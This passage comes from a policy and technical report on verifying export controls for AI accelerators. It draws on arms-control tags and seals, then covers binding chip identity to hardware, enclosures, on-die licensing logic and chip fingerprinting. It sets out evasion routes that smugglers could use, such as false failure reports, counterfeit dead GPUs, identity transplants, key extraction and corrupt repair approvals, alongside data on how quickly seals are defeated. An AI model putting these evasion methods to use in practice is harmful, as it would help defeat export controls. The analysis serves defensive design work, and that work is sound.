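Smugglers could also use a fixed threshold to work out how many GPUs they could take without being investigated. If officials investigated a fleet of 10,000 GPUs only after 97 failure reports in a year, an operator with 45 real failures could falsely report another 50, worth $1.25 million at $25,000 each. Once a registry had collected enough data, it would be better to compare each operator's failure rate with the rates other operators reported for GPUs of the same model, similar age and similar load.

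Error logs are weak evidence that a GPU is unusable. Cui and colleagues counted 14,821 critical errors on Delta's A100s and 1,821 on its H100s, but the operators replaced only six GPUs. They dealt with most of the serious faults by resetting the GPU or restarting the machine. An operator could therefore produce a genuine log full of errors from a GPU that still works.

This is why the balance equation counts chips proven destroyed, not chips reported dead. The operator would have to hand each failed GPU to the manufacturer or an inspector, who would identify and then destroy it. Even an honestly reported failure is a risk if the operator keeps the GPU, because a repair shop may be able to revive it.

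Identifying a dead GPU is harder than identifying a working one. Delta's four failed A100s would not start, so they could not have signed anything. A smuggler could therefore keep the real GPU and hand in a non-working counterfeit, such as relabelled scrap, as the broken one. The inspector should try to read the ECID through the test port, and send the GPU to a laboratory if that fails. The registry should also keep the public keys of GPUs that operators have written off. If one of those GPUs signs a ping again, the failure report was false or somebody has repaired the chip.

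## Tags and seals in arms control

Arms-control negotiators worked on substitution long before anyone tried to track AI chips. Inspectors had to tell permitted weapons from extra or fake ones, while the inspected country owned the weapons and controlled the buildings. Their main tools were tags, which identify an item, and seals, which show whether someone has opened or removed something.

### The untagged-item rule

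A complete ban on a weapon is fairly easy to verify, because a single sighting proves a violation, but a numerical limit is harder. Suppose inspectors see 30 missiles at one base in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The country might have 120 missiles, or it might have moved the same 50 around. Inspectors could find out by visiting every base at once, but this would take a very large staff and would show the inspecting country where to aim a surprise attack.

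Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, proposed turning a limit on the number of weapons into a ban on untagged weapons. The treaty parties would make exactly as many tags as there were permitted weapons, such as 500 tags for a limit of 500 missiles, and attach one to each permitted weapon. Any weapon without a valid tag would then be a violation, and an inspector who found one would not need to know the total.

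Inspectors can check such a ban by sampling. In one of Fetter and Garwin's examples, a country hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area, and the inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding any given missile there. One illegal missile therefore has a 0.2% chance of discovery per inspection. With four inspections a year for two years, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 is

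*P* = 1 − 0.998⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The number of legal missiles does not affect the result, just as the size of the fleet does not affect how many servers an inspector has to test. But the result assumes the illegal missiles are scattered. If the country parked all 100 in one spot, the inspectors would have to pick the right 1% of the area, and the chance of detection over two years would fall to about 8%.

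The rule also depends on the tags. Three of the nine requirements that Fetter and Garwin set concern substitution: nobody should be able to copy a tag, move it to another weapon without detection, or fool the tag reader, for example by relaying its signals to a genuine tag somewhere else. Most of the others protect the weapon's owner. A tag should not reveal secrets, help an enemy find the weapon or interfere with its operation, and it should cost no more than a few percent of the weapon's price.

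A tag can be removable as long as removing it leaves a trace, but it has to be on the right part. A permanent tag on a tank's fender is little use, because the owner can unbolt the fender and use it to move one tank after another past the inspectors. A tag on the turret is much better, since the turret is valuable and hard to swap, and limiting turrets effectively limits tanks. By the same reasoning, a tag on a GPU's compute die is much better than one on its circuit board.

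Fetter and Garwin accepted that tags could not reveal a hidden stockpile, but expected them to make it more expensive to keep one. A cheater could not send untagged missiles through inspected factories, test ranges or repair depots, and would need secret ones. They also doubted that an inspector would ever encounter an untagged missile. A cheater would find an excuse to delay or refuse the visit, and the monitoring country would have to act on that delay or refusal.

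### The identifiers in START and New START

The United States demonstrated a high-security tag to Soviet negotiators in 1989, according to *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994), a contractor's report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in 1991, used a much simpler identifier, a production number that the inspected country applied with its own technology (US State Department, *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to the treaty). Only intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers had to carry one.

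Existing missiles had the number on their launch canisters. New missiles had one number on the canister and another on the first stage, and the owner had to declare each pair. Inspectors usually read the canister number. They could read the first-stage number only if it was visible without opening the canister, or if the owner took the missile out to destroy it. At monitored factories, the owner had to give the resident monitors a new missile's number before the missile left.

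New START, which ran from 2011 to February 2026, extended the identifiers to every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a missile's number went on the first stage, with copies on any canister and on or near the launcher. Each country gave the other a list of its numbers and could not change them. Visiting inspectors could read the numbers on missiles selected for a warhead inspection and on the undeployed missiles at the site, but their escort chose where they stood to do so.

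These numbers met few of Fetter and Garwin's requirements. Nothing physical stopped a country from painting the same number on two missiles, and inspectors would have noticed only if they came across both. The declared pairing of canister and first stage gave some protection against swapping, though under START the inspectors could seldom see both numbers. The treaties therefore relied heavily on other measures, including factory monitors, declared bases and satellites. A plain number can be good enough when the items are few, large and closely watched, so its use on missiles is weak support for using serial numbers to track GPUs.

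### Tags that are hard to copy

The tag that the Soviet delegation saw was the reflective particle tag, from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Tolk describes the method in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*. A technician mixes crushed crystals of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, into clear plastic and paints the mixture onto the item. A reader then lights the patch from several directions and records an image for each. Different crystal faces reflect the light each time, so each image shows a different pattern of bright spots. On later visits, inspectors repeat the images and compare them with the originals.

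A counterfeiter would have to place thousands of crystals in the right positions and at the right angles. Tolk credits the idea to Don Bauder of Sandia, who reasoned that anyone with the same technology can reproduce a designed pattern, and that any flat pattern or surface feature can also be copied. The hardest thing to copy is a random three-dimensional pattern. The plastic that holds the crystals in place also protects against transfer and removal. It grips the surface so firmly that peeling it off breaks it into small pieces and destroys the pattern.

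Particle tags were secure but awkward to read, because the reader had to return to within about a millimetre of its earlier position. Experienced staff could match photographs reliably, but they could not spot the small deviations in a careful forgery, so a computer had to compare the images. Hill and colleagues describe a later reader whose settings kept the chances of a false match and a false mismatch each below one in a million. It still had to dock with the tag, a limitation that Sandia National Laboratories later tried to remove with a handheld version. Tolk considered particle tags the most secure then available, but worked at the laboratory that invented them.

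Other researchers tried to identify a weapon by its own material, so that they didn't need to attach a tag. The fibreglass casing of a missile scatters ultrasound in a pattern that depends on its internal structure. In tests that Hill and colleagues report, this method very rarely confused two different spots, but it too often failed to recognise the same spot, especially when the scanner had shifted slightly. Another method vibrated a whole object and recorded its resonant frequencies. The contractor tried this on Minuteman missiles and found it promising but not repeatable enough. DeVolpi, of Argonne National Laboratory, suggested mapping a surface with an electron microscope or taking a plastic cast of it.

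With these methods the identity is part of the item, so nobody can move it to another item, but someone could still sand or scratch it away. A treaty discourages this because a missile without its fingerprint looks illegal. A chip smuggler has the opposite incentive, since a GPU that nobody can identify is easier to sell.

### The buddy tag

States with nuclear weapons are reluctant to let a rival attach anything to those weapons. In the early 1990s Sandia therefore devised a tag that, according to *Buddy Tag's motion sensing and analysis subsystem*, does not have to be attached to the missile. In *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (2017), DeLand, Glaser and colleagues revived the idea for warheads and built a prototype.

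The monitoring country provides one buddy tag for each declared warhead, and the country that owns the warheads keeps the tags near them. Once the monitoring country announces an inspection, no warheads or tags may enter or leave the site. Inspectors arrive a day or two later and count both. If there are 20 warheads and 19 tags, the owner has one warhead too many. The owner cannot rush in a spare tag from another base, because a motion sensor in each tag shows whether anyone has moved it since the announcement.

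The monitoring country can make the tags hard to copy because it builds and checks them itself. The motion sensor replaces glue as the protection against transfer. Removal matters less because there is no attachment to break, but the owner must not be able to secretly move a surplus warhead off the site before the inspectors arrive. That is harder to prevent with warheads than with missiles, and DeLand and colleagues did not study how to guard the perimeter. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* describes later work that focused on the motion detector and produced one using accelerometers that are free of export controls.

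Buddy tags would be poorly suited to the Johor data centre. A GPU is much smaller than a warhead, and a cloud company could hardly stop all deliveries for two days whenever an inspector visited. The tags also only help to count objects, so a dummy GPU with a buddy tag beside it would pass unless the inspector tested the dummy too.

### How quickly seals fail

A seal leaves evidence that somebody has opened a container or a door. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses one with a coin-sized metal cup that snaps shut over the ends of a wire loop, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Anyone opening the container has to cut the wire or force the cup. More elaborate seals use a loop of optical fibres. Some send light through the loop several times a second and record any interruption, while others have a random pattern of fibre ends that inspectors photograph and compare later.

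Damage that is hard to repair is meant to prevent removal, and a serial number or random pattern is meant to prevent copying. In practice, neither has stopped people for long. The best evidence comes from Roger Johnston, who led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tried to defeat seals, meaning to open them and then close or replace them without detection. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives results for 244 designs, 46 of which were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. The team defeated every design with basic tools.

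| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat a seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of the first attack on a design | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each later attack | 62 cents | 5 cents |

Expensive seals were hardly better. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds to the average defeat time. Electronic seals had more parts to attack, and inspectors tended to trust the electronic reader even when the seal was visibly damaged. Johnston (2001) had already warned in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* that sophisticated technology does not automatically improve security, and that few designers had disarmament in mind.

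The attackers also improved with practice. Slides for a 2005 conference talk (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, in *Nuclear Safeguards & Security*) give an average defeat time of 2.7 minutes for the first 213 seal designs. That average halved after the team added 31 more designs. The additions alone could not have caused so large a drop, so the team had probably found faster attacks on seals it had already tested.

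These figures are for trained people who had studied each seal, and the times exclude practice. Most of the figures also come from one team, whose leader was promoting a new kind of seal. However, Hill and colleagues report that the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory had been unable to open one experimental loop seal without detection, although the Los Alamos results suggest that it might eventually have been defeated.

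About 60% of the attacks by Johnston's team had simple, cheap countermeasures and another 30% had more complicated ones, so Johnston did not conclude that seals are useless. Many of the countermeasures involved changing the inspector's habits more than the seal. For example, inspectors could carry an untouched seal for comparison, which few did. Training matters too. At a conference on security seals, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts to pick out food and medicine packages that an undergraduate had tampered with, and the experts did no better than chance.

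Johnston thought seals were weak mainly because they have to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to erase it. The proposed remedy is a seal that starts with a secret number known only to the inspectors and destroys it the moment anyone opens the container. The intruder then has nothing to erase and does not know what number to put in a counterfeit. If the number is four bytes long, a guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right. The team built one such seal from less than $8 of parts. *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024) describes a different approach, a Sandia container filled with material that turns brown if someone tampers with it.

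Treaty inspectors face a difficulty that ordinary security guards do not. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) points out that the likely cheater owns the site, has the resources of a state and may insist on handling the seals itself while the inspectors watch. A site employee could then leave a seal slightly open, or palm it and fit another. The paper also warns against relying on inventory tags for security. Radio tags and similar labels are good for counting stock, but the team found them easy to move or imitate.

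### From missiles to accelerators

An arms treaty usually sets a maximum, so a cheater has too many weapons, whereas a smuggler who diverts GPUs licensed for export to Johor leaves too few there. The untagged-item rule would expose unregistered GPUs in the data centre, but not the diversion of a registered one to Shenzhen. An export authority therefore also needs the converse rule, that every registered identity must have its own working GPU. Dummies and transplants are ways of breaking this converse rule. The untagged-item rule would apply directly to a future treaty that capped each country's computing power, of the kind Scher and Thiergart consider.

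Scale is another difference. New START allowed each side 800 deployed and undeployed launchers and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, whereas Nvidia's monitoring tool alone covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe is closer in scale. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, expected it to cover more than 140,000 tanks, guns and other items in 21 countries, and argued that tags would make the task manageable. According to Hill and colleagues, however, the US contractor concluded in 1991 that tagging a large share of the equipment in active units was impractical and probably impossible to negotiate. It recommended using serial numbers to track the destruction of most equipment, and tags only for combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

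That precedent would be discouraging if someone had to press a reader against each GPU, but a GPU that signs messages can respond over a network in milliseconds, so a verifier can check all 100,000 every day. Satellites, which might photograph an illegal tank by chance, will not help find illegal GPUs, because GPUs operate indoors. An illegal GPU will probably be discovered only if someone searches for it or informs on its owner.

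Attacks also cost less per item when there are more items to attack. If it costs $1 million to learn how to defeat a tag, that is $10,000 each for 100 missiles but $100 each for 10,000 GPUs. The Los Alamos team's costs also fell with repetition, from an average of $78 for the first attack on a design to 62 cents for the next. A tag for GPUs should therefore use a different secret in each GPU, so that breaking into one does not expose the others, and each further attack should also be slow and expensive.

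Repairs are a problem for seals in particular, because every routine GPU replacement would break a seal on the server and someone trustworthy would have to fit a new seal. Fetter and Garwin feared that a cheater might cause false alarms to hide a real violation among them, and frequent repairs at a data centre would make this easier.

The hope that cheaters would have to build a costly secret support system also applies poorly to AI chips. A country with untagged missiles needs hidden depots and people trained to work in them, whereas a buyer of smuggled GPUs in China can use existing repair shops. Chips are also harder to control because, unlike missiles, they pass through dealers. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the paperwork for every chip because there are so many small resellers around the world.

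The advice about the inspected party's control of the site is still sound. Fetter and Garwin expected a cheater to keep inspectors away from an untagged missile. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly let the inspector in, which was less risky because the dummies needed only a label to pass. The warning about inventory tags applies to any registry that treats a printed serial number as proof of identity.

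Chips are easier to tag than missiles in two ways. A missile's tag must not reveal the missile's location, but a GPU's tag can, because location is what the verifier wants to know, although owners may still want to keep commercial details private. The manufacturer can also install the tag before the buyer receives the chip, whereas START let each country number its own missiles. This second advantage would disappear in a treaty between countries that make their own chips, unless inspectors could watch the factories.

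Fetter and Garwin proposed an electronic tag that would hold a list of secret numbers, revealing and then erasing one at each reading. A GPU's signature on a fresh random number does the same job without a list that could run out. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designed a chip that combined a unique identity, encryption and a sensor for movements of less than a hundredth of a millimetre. Hill and colleagues report that the contractor reviewed electronic tags and thought they had great potential for arms control, but found that the commercial ones still needed better data security and a reliable way to attach them to the item. A key inside the compute die solves the attachment problem for that die, but not for the rest of the accelerator.

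## Binding identity to the whole working device

A key in the compute die identifies only that die, but a registry is meant to track working accelerators. The die is useless without memory, a board and a server, and training a large model takes thousands of accelerators working together. Engineers can tie an accelerator's identity to more or fewer of these parts. Binding is the minimum cost of separating a device's identity from its computing ability without detection.

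Suppose a smuggler wants to do this to *N* GPUs. With any one method, the cost per GPU is roughly

*F*/*N* + *c* + *qV*,

where *F* is the cost of developing the method, *c* is the cost of applying it to one GPU, *q* is the chance of ruining the GPU and *V* is the GPU's value. Binding is the lowest such figure among all the methods that would escape detection. For illustration, take a method that costs $5 million to develop and $2,000 to apply, and that ruins one $25,000 GPU in five. It costs $57,000 per GPU for 100 GPUs, but only $7,500 per GPU for 10,000.

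A good design therefore makes *c* and *q* large. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga drafted a rule that would set higher export limits for chips with good security, such as features that take significant time or money to remove from each chip.

Strengthening one part of a device may achieve nothing, because a smuggler can choose the cheapest way to evade tracking. Extracting a key from the die might cost $57,000. But if the registry also accepts a signature from a security chip on the board, a smuggler can leave that chip in Johor and pay a repair shop perhaps $2,800 to move the GPU to another board.

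### Five levels of binding

| Level | What it prevents | What it costs | What shipping hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to die | Leaving the identity behind on a board or label | Little, if the die already has a key | H100s have a key in the die |
| Die to package and memory | Letting one die answer for a package that has lost other parts | Attestation may fail after a memory repair | H100 attestation can detect changed memory channels |
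| Package to board | Using the GPU's old board as a stand-in | New pairing after a board repair | The GPU and the board's security chip sign separately |
| Board to server | Removing GPUs from a chassis that stays registered | A new record whenever a listed part changes | Signed inventories, and joint attestation of eight GPUs |
| Server to cluster | Using diverted servers in an unregistered cluster | One repair can affect thousands of GPUs | Attestation of whole racks, but no enforced limits on partners |

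At the level of the die, the main remaining attack is to extract the key. Binding identity at higher levels protects against a smuggler who takes the device apart. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that an attacker who cannot breach a chip may still find a weakness where it connects to other parts. They suggest component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and will not work in a new combination. Pairing a GPU with its memory and board would obstruct the kind of rebuilding that Shenzhen workshops do with gaming cards, unless leaked firmware could switch the check off.

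None of these levels stops a smuggler from taking the whole larger unit. If the smuggler moves the entire Johor server to Shenzhen, all its parts still match, and the registry has to rely on late or missing ping replies to detect the move. Tighter binding still makes it harder to leave a convincing decoy behind.

### Signed inventories

The simplest way to bind parts to a server is to sign a list of them. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for security hardware, calls such a signed list a Platform Certificate. According to the group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile*, the certificate asserts that a particular machine contains one or more unique roots of trust and a specific set of components. It can include each component's manufacturer, model and serial number.

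Before shipping the machine, the manufacturer makes and signs a list of its parts. When the machine arrives, the buyer's software reads the parts and compares them with the list. If somebody has replaced one of the eight GPUs, the replacement's serial number will not match.

This already works for ordinary computers. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Diamond and colleagues, 2022) is a guide to such checks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's equipment list for the project includes tools from Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise that verify the components of their servers.

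However, a substitute that reports the old GPU's serial number will match the list, so an inventory for export control should include the GPUs' public keys as well. It could also include keys for network parts that support attestation, such as Nvidia's ConnectX adapters.

Nvidia's confidential computing products include some joint attestation. Nvidia says that in one mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s, attestation covers all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Intel recommends checking the processor and GPU together because it considers this more secure than checking the GPU alone. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin rack extends the protected group to 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them.

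Converge Digest reports that Nvidia's own tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, monitors the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The service can therefore monitor the H200s that the United States still allows into China case by case, but it does not verify their identity through attestation.

### Parts that check one another

Valid signatures from a set of parts do not prove that the parts are in the same machine. In a GB200 switch tray, a management controller collects signed reports from many of the parts and passes them to the verifier, according to Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*. An operator who controlled the path between the parts and the controller might be able to insert a genuine report from a part in another building.

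Nvidia's engineers regard this work as unfinished. In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) wrote that the challenges the company had encountered included binding separate components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI models from theft, would require mutual authentication, in which accelerators authenticate each other directly before exchanging data instead of relying on the server's main processor to verify them. If a smuggler left the part that holds a GPU's identity in Johor and ran the rest in Shenzhen, the other accelerators there would not exchange data with it because it could no longer authenticate itself. This works only if the operator cannot switch the check off, whereas operators can switch off confidential mode on today's GPUs.

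Mutual authentication can also restrict which GPUs work together. O’Gara and colleagues describe two versions:

- In a fixed set, the manufacturer authorises a group of chips to communicate with each other at high speed. Each chip can exchange only a little data with anything outside the group.
- With an adjustable cap, any chip can join, but each chip will communicate with only so many others. A regulator or another trusted body can change the number.

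Scher and Thiergart describe a set of 128 chips with enough outside bandwidth to send text to users, but too little to share the updates needed to train across several sets. They proposed this to limit training, but it would also make smuggling harder. A single GPU taken from its set would be of little use in a new cluster, so a smuggler would want all 128, and 128 GPUs going silent together would be hard to explain as a routine fault.

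Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the necessary restrictions in the chips as speculative and notes that enforced limits of this kind do not yet exist. If tampering is possible at all, an attacker could also get round the restrictions by breaking only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could carry combined training updates between sets that are supposed to be separate. The cost per usable GPU could therefore be low even if breaking each chip was expensive.

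### Enclosures

An enclosure binds parts together physically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that seals the AI chip, its memory and a small supervising processor in one container. If sensors detect an attempt to open the container, the device wipes its secrets, including the key it uses to sign claims.

This is a strong defence against identity transplant, because anyone who opens the enclosure to take out the GPU destroys the identity they meant to leave in Johor. But wiping the key doesn't stop the GPU from computing in Shenzhen. To prevent that, the design has an optional response that blows many microscopic fuses in the chip and ruins it.

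A simpler enclosure only shows whether it has been opened. The think tank CNAS (2024) suggested that this could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Petrie and Aarne (2025) accept in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that some older seals may not be perfectly secure, but think it would probably be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being detected. That seems optimistic for export controls, because the smuggler may own the data centre and control its cameras. The enclosure would have to preserve reliable evidence until the next visit, and ordinary seals have a poor record of doing so.

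Another option is to derive the signing key from the enclosure. A conductive mesh in the wall has slightly different electrical properties in every unit, and the device measures them to calculate its key. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. Unlike intrusion sensors, this needs no battery. But Petrie and Aarne note that generating the key might take seconds, so the device may also need sensors to respond to a fast attack.

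Heat is a serious obstacle because an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which must leave the enclosure without creating an opening for tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path inside, or passing heat between two separate liquid loops at the enclosure wall. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the chip's fast data links must also cross the enclosure boundary.

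An enclosure can surround a chip, a board, a tray, a rack or a building. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need less adaptation to each accelerator, but they are harder to keep sealed. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate seen on the Delta system, the chance that at least one GPU fails within five years is about 16% for an eight-GPU tray and 80% for a 72-GPU rack.

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare capacity so that nobody has to open the enclosure after the first few failures. A rack that could lose four of its 72 GPUs would have about a 97% chance of lasting five years, counting GPU failures alone. Those four GPUs are 5.6% of the total, and Petrie and Aarne consider a cost increase of roughly 1–2% acceptable in typical cases, or 5% if regulations require it, so this much spare capacity would be slightly too expensive.

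Enclosures with these protections exist for small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under the relevant US standard. Nobody has publicly broken those four, though someone broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think national governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. It is therefore unknown how well an enclosure's binding would hold against the most capable attackers.

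### Security logic spread across the die

A sealed box can have a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small security circuits throughout the compute die. Each circuit performs a simple but essential job, such as sending data left or right, and stops if it has not recently received permission.

1. When the chip starts, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
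2. The block generates a random number, which leaves the chip and goes to an authoriser, probably through the owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops again.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable the blocks without damaging the essential circuits right beside them. If the attacker had to alter all 10,000 blocks and each alteration had a 99.9% chance of causing no damage, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive, so *q* in the formula would be almost 1.

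Petrie wants the design to withstand a secret project that has about $1 billion to unlock 10,000 or more chips. That is up to $100,000 per chip, four times the assumed price of an H100.

The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use, but its layout would also resist identity transplant. The security logic is spread through the computing circuits, so a smuggler could not remove it and leave it in Johor. However, the main design does not identify the chip. It stores no secret that an attacker could extract, but this also means the chip has nothing to sign with, and its random numbers do not show which chip produced them. A smuggler could forward the numbers from Shenzhen through the Johor office and send the licences back. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so the delay would not matter.

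The blocks would need secrets of their own to serve as an identity. Petrie sketches an alternative block that stores a secret key, in case quantum computers break the main design's signatures. If each block had a different key, a registry could challenge a few blocks at random, and a forger would have to extract thousands of secrets, rather than one, from a single die. Petrie also suggests that blocks could attest to the computations they had allowed. Combining these ideas would bind identity to computing very tightly, but nobody appears to have designed a chip that does so.

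Ansari compares the distributed blocks with a single supervising processor in an enclosure. The blocks are redundant but exposed across the whole chip, while the enclosed processor is easier to protect but is a single point of failure. Ansari judges that both need research and development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that security hardware built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development from when a manufacturer starts work, so one that started at the end of 2026 would reach that point between 2030 and 2034.

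### When a repair looks like tampering

A legitimate repair has already made genuine Nvidia GPUs fail attestation. Some Hopper GPUs develop faults in their HBM3, the stacked memory beside the die. Nvidia says in an advisory that it introduced the repair to spare customers unnecessary returns. Diagnostic software blows fuses that permanently disable the faulty memory channels, and the GPU keeps working without them.

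Blowing the fuses changes the hardware measurements that a verifier checks during attestation. Nvidia's older drivers did not recognise the new measurements as valid, so the check failed with a mismatch error. The advisory lists five affected driver versions, tells customers to upgrade to r550.127.05 or later, and says the failures are not a security vulnerability.

The die was the same, and presumably its key was too, so a registry that checked only the key would have flagged nothing. Checking the memory configuration as well would have flagged an honest owner. Because the advisory tells customers to refer their security teams to it, a dishonest owner could cite it to excuse a real mismatch. A verifier can test that excuse by having the owner upgrade the driver and rerun the check.

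False alarms rise quickly as the binding gets tighter. In a fleet of 10,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, technicians would replace 45 GPUs a year at the 0.45% rate. If each server's inventory also included 20 other parts, such as processors and network adapters, and technicians replaced 2% of those each year (both figures are invented), that would add 500 replacements across the 1,250 servers. The table shows what happens if every replacement sets off an alarm.

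| Identity bound to | Alarms a year from honest repairs | GPUs affected each time | How often each unit fails its check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 45 | 1 | Once in about 220 years |
| Eight-GPU server | 545 | 8 | Once in 2.3 years |
| Rack of 72 GPUs | 545 | 72 | Every three months |
| Whole cluster | 545 | 10,000 | Three times every two days |

If a smuggler also takes ten GPUs in the same year, a registry of dies produces 55 alarms, of which 18% are real, while a registry of servers produces 555, of which less than 2% are real. An understaffed agency would soon stop investigating alarms from the registry of servers.

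False alarms from an enclosure could be more expensive. If each GPU had its own enclosure, and one in 1,000 went off by mistake each year, the fleet of 10,000 GPUs would have ten false alarms a year. If each one destroyed its chip, the owner would lose $250,000 worth of GPUs a year.

Owners therefore need an authorised way to re-register a repaired machine. The Trusted Computing Group's format for this, the Delta Platform Certificate, records changes made after a machine leaves the factory. Any organisation can issue one, and the verifier must decide which issuers to trust. For fixed sets, O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement of broken chips as an open question.

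A corrupt technician with authority to approve repairs could cover up a theft by certifying that a GPU had failed and been replaced with a weaker card, while the working GPU went to Shenzhen. Ten false GPU replacements would stand out among 45 real ones, but could easily go unnoticed among 545 repairs of all kinds. The registry should therefore record GPU replacements separately from other repairs. It could let an approved technician record a new network adapter without anyone else's approval, but close a GPU's entry only when somebody hands over the old GPU.

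### The die or the cluster

The argument for binding identity only to the die is that the die is the scarce part. A smuggler who loses a chassis or network adapter can buy another. A registry of dies can use keys that H100s already have, and most repairs do not affect it.

If identity is bound only to the die, a cheap device in Johor with an extracted key could answer every ping, and no other part would provide evidence of the swap. Supporters of this approach can reply that every die has a different key, so the smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for each GPU and might ruin some of them. A timed challenge could also test whether the device using the key is a full accelerator.

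The argument for binding identity to the server or cluster is that large-scale training depends on many accelerators working together. A copied key might be enough to pass a landmark server's check, but it would be harder to pass a check that also requires exchanging data with seven neighbouring GPUs as the real GPU would. A missing group of accelerators is also easier to notice than a single missing chip.

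Repairs are the most serious difficulty with this approach. If a bribed technician can re-register a server for a few thousand dollars, that becomes the cheapest attack, and the checks between parts do not strengthen the binding. The best response is to let technicians change a server's record but never transfer a die's identity. A corrupt technician could then hide a moved network adapter, but not a missing GPU. This makes the die the basis of identity again, with the server's inventory as supporting evidence.

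For export controls, that combination seems better than tying identity to a whole cluster. It uses features that already exist on some hardware, and most repairs would not make a GPU suspect. Enforced fixed sets would be more useful for a treaty that limited large training runs, but they may become less effective before anyone builds them. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, so smugglers have less need to keep GPUs in one tightly connected group.

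## Identifying a chip by its manufacturing variation

A key in the compute die is a stored number, so anyone who extracts it can copy it perfectly. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia's confidential-computing system, which relies on such a key, is not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. An attacker might read the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying each GPU by small differences in how it behaves.

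### Why identical chips differ

Factories make chips to within a tolerance, so some transistors and wires are slightly faster in one die than in another of the same design. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) measured such differences in a data-centre GPU that uses the same AD102 die as the RTX 4090. It timed how long each of the GPU's 142 groups of cores took to fetch data from a cache they all share.

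On one L40, the average time ranged from about 250 to 307 clock cycles, depending on which group made the request. A second L40 had almost the same overall average (277.8 cycles against 277.5), but its fast and slow groups were in different places. Corresponding groups on the two chips typically differed by about 12 cycles, whereas repeated measurements of one group varied by less than 0.01. A classifier told the two chips apart every time.

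Disabled parts probably explain some of the difference. An L40 leaves two of the AD102's 144 core groups inactive, and which two can vary from chip to chip. There are 10,296 possible pairs, so in a registry of 100,000 L40s, about ten chips on average would have the same pair disabled. Telling those chips apart would require finer variation. Alpay and Başaran accept that two chips are too few to show how fingerprints vary across a population.

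### Physically unclonable functions

A fixed fingerprint such as this timing map is a poor defence against a dishonest owner, who can record it once and keep sending the recording after the chip has gone. The same weakness limits the scheme in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), which is designed for people who rent GPUs and combines a timing map with a network location check. The location check placed one rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The paper's argument that a stand-in could not reproduce the registered GPU's map holds only if the operator cannot replay a recording.

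A physically unclonable function (PUF) gets round this by returning a response that depends on both an input number, called the challenge, and the chip's random manufacturing variations. In the classic version, a signal travels along two paths through a circuit at once. The challenge sets the route, and the response is 0 or 1 depending on which path is faster. "Unclonable" means that even the manufacturer cannot deliberately make a second chip with the same variations, but software may still be able to imitate the chip's responses.

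Tee and Happel's scheme has two phases:

1. In the registration phase, before a GPU is sold, somebody trusted runs the function on it with many random challenges, which they call seeds, and stores the resulting fingerprints.
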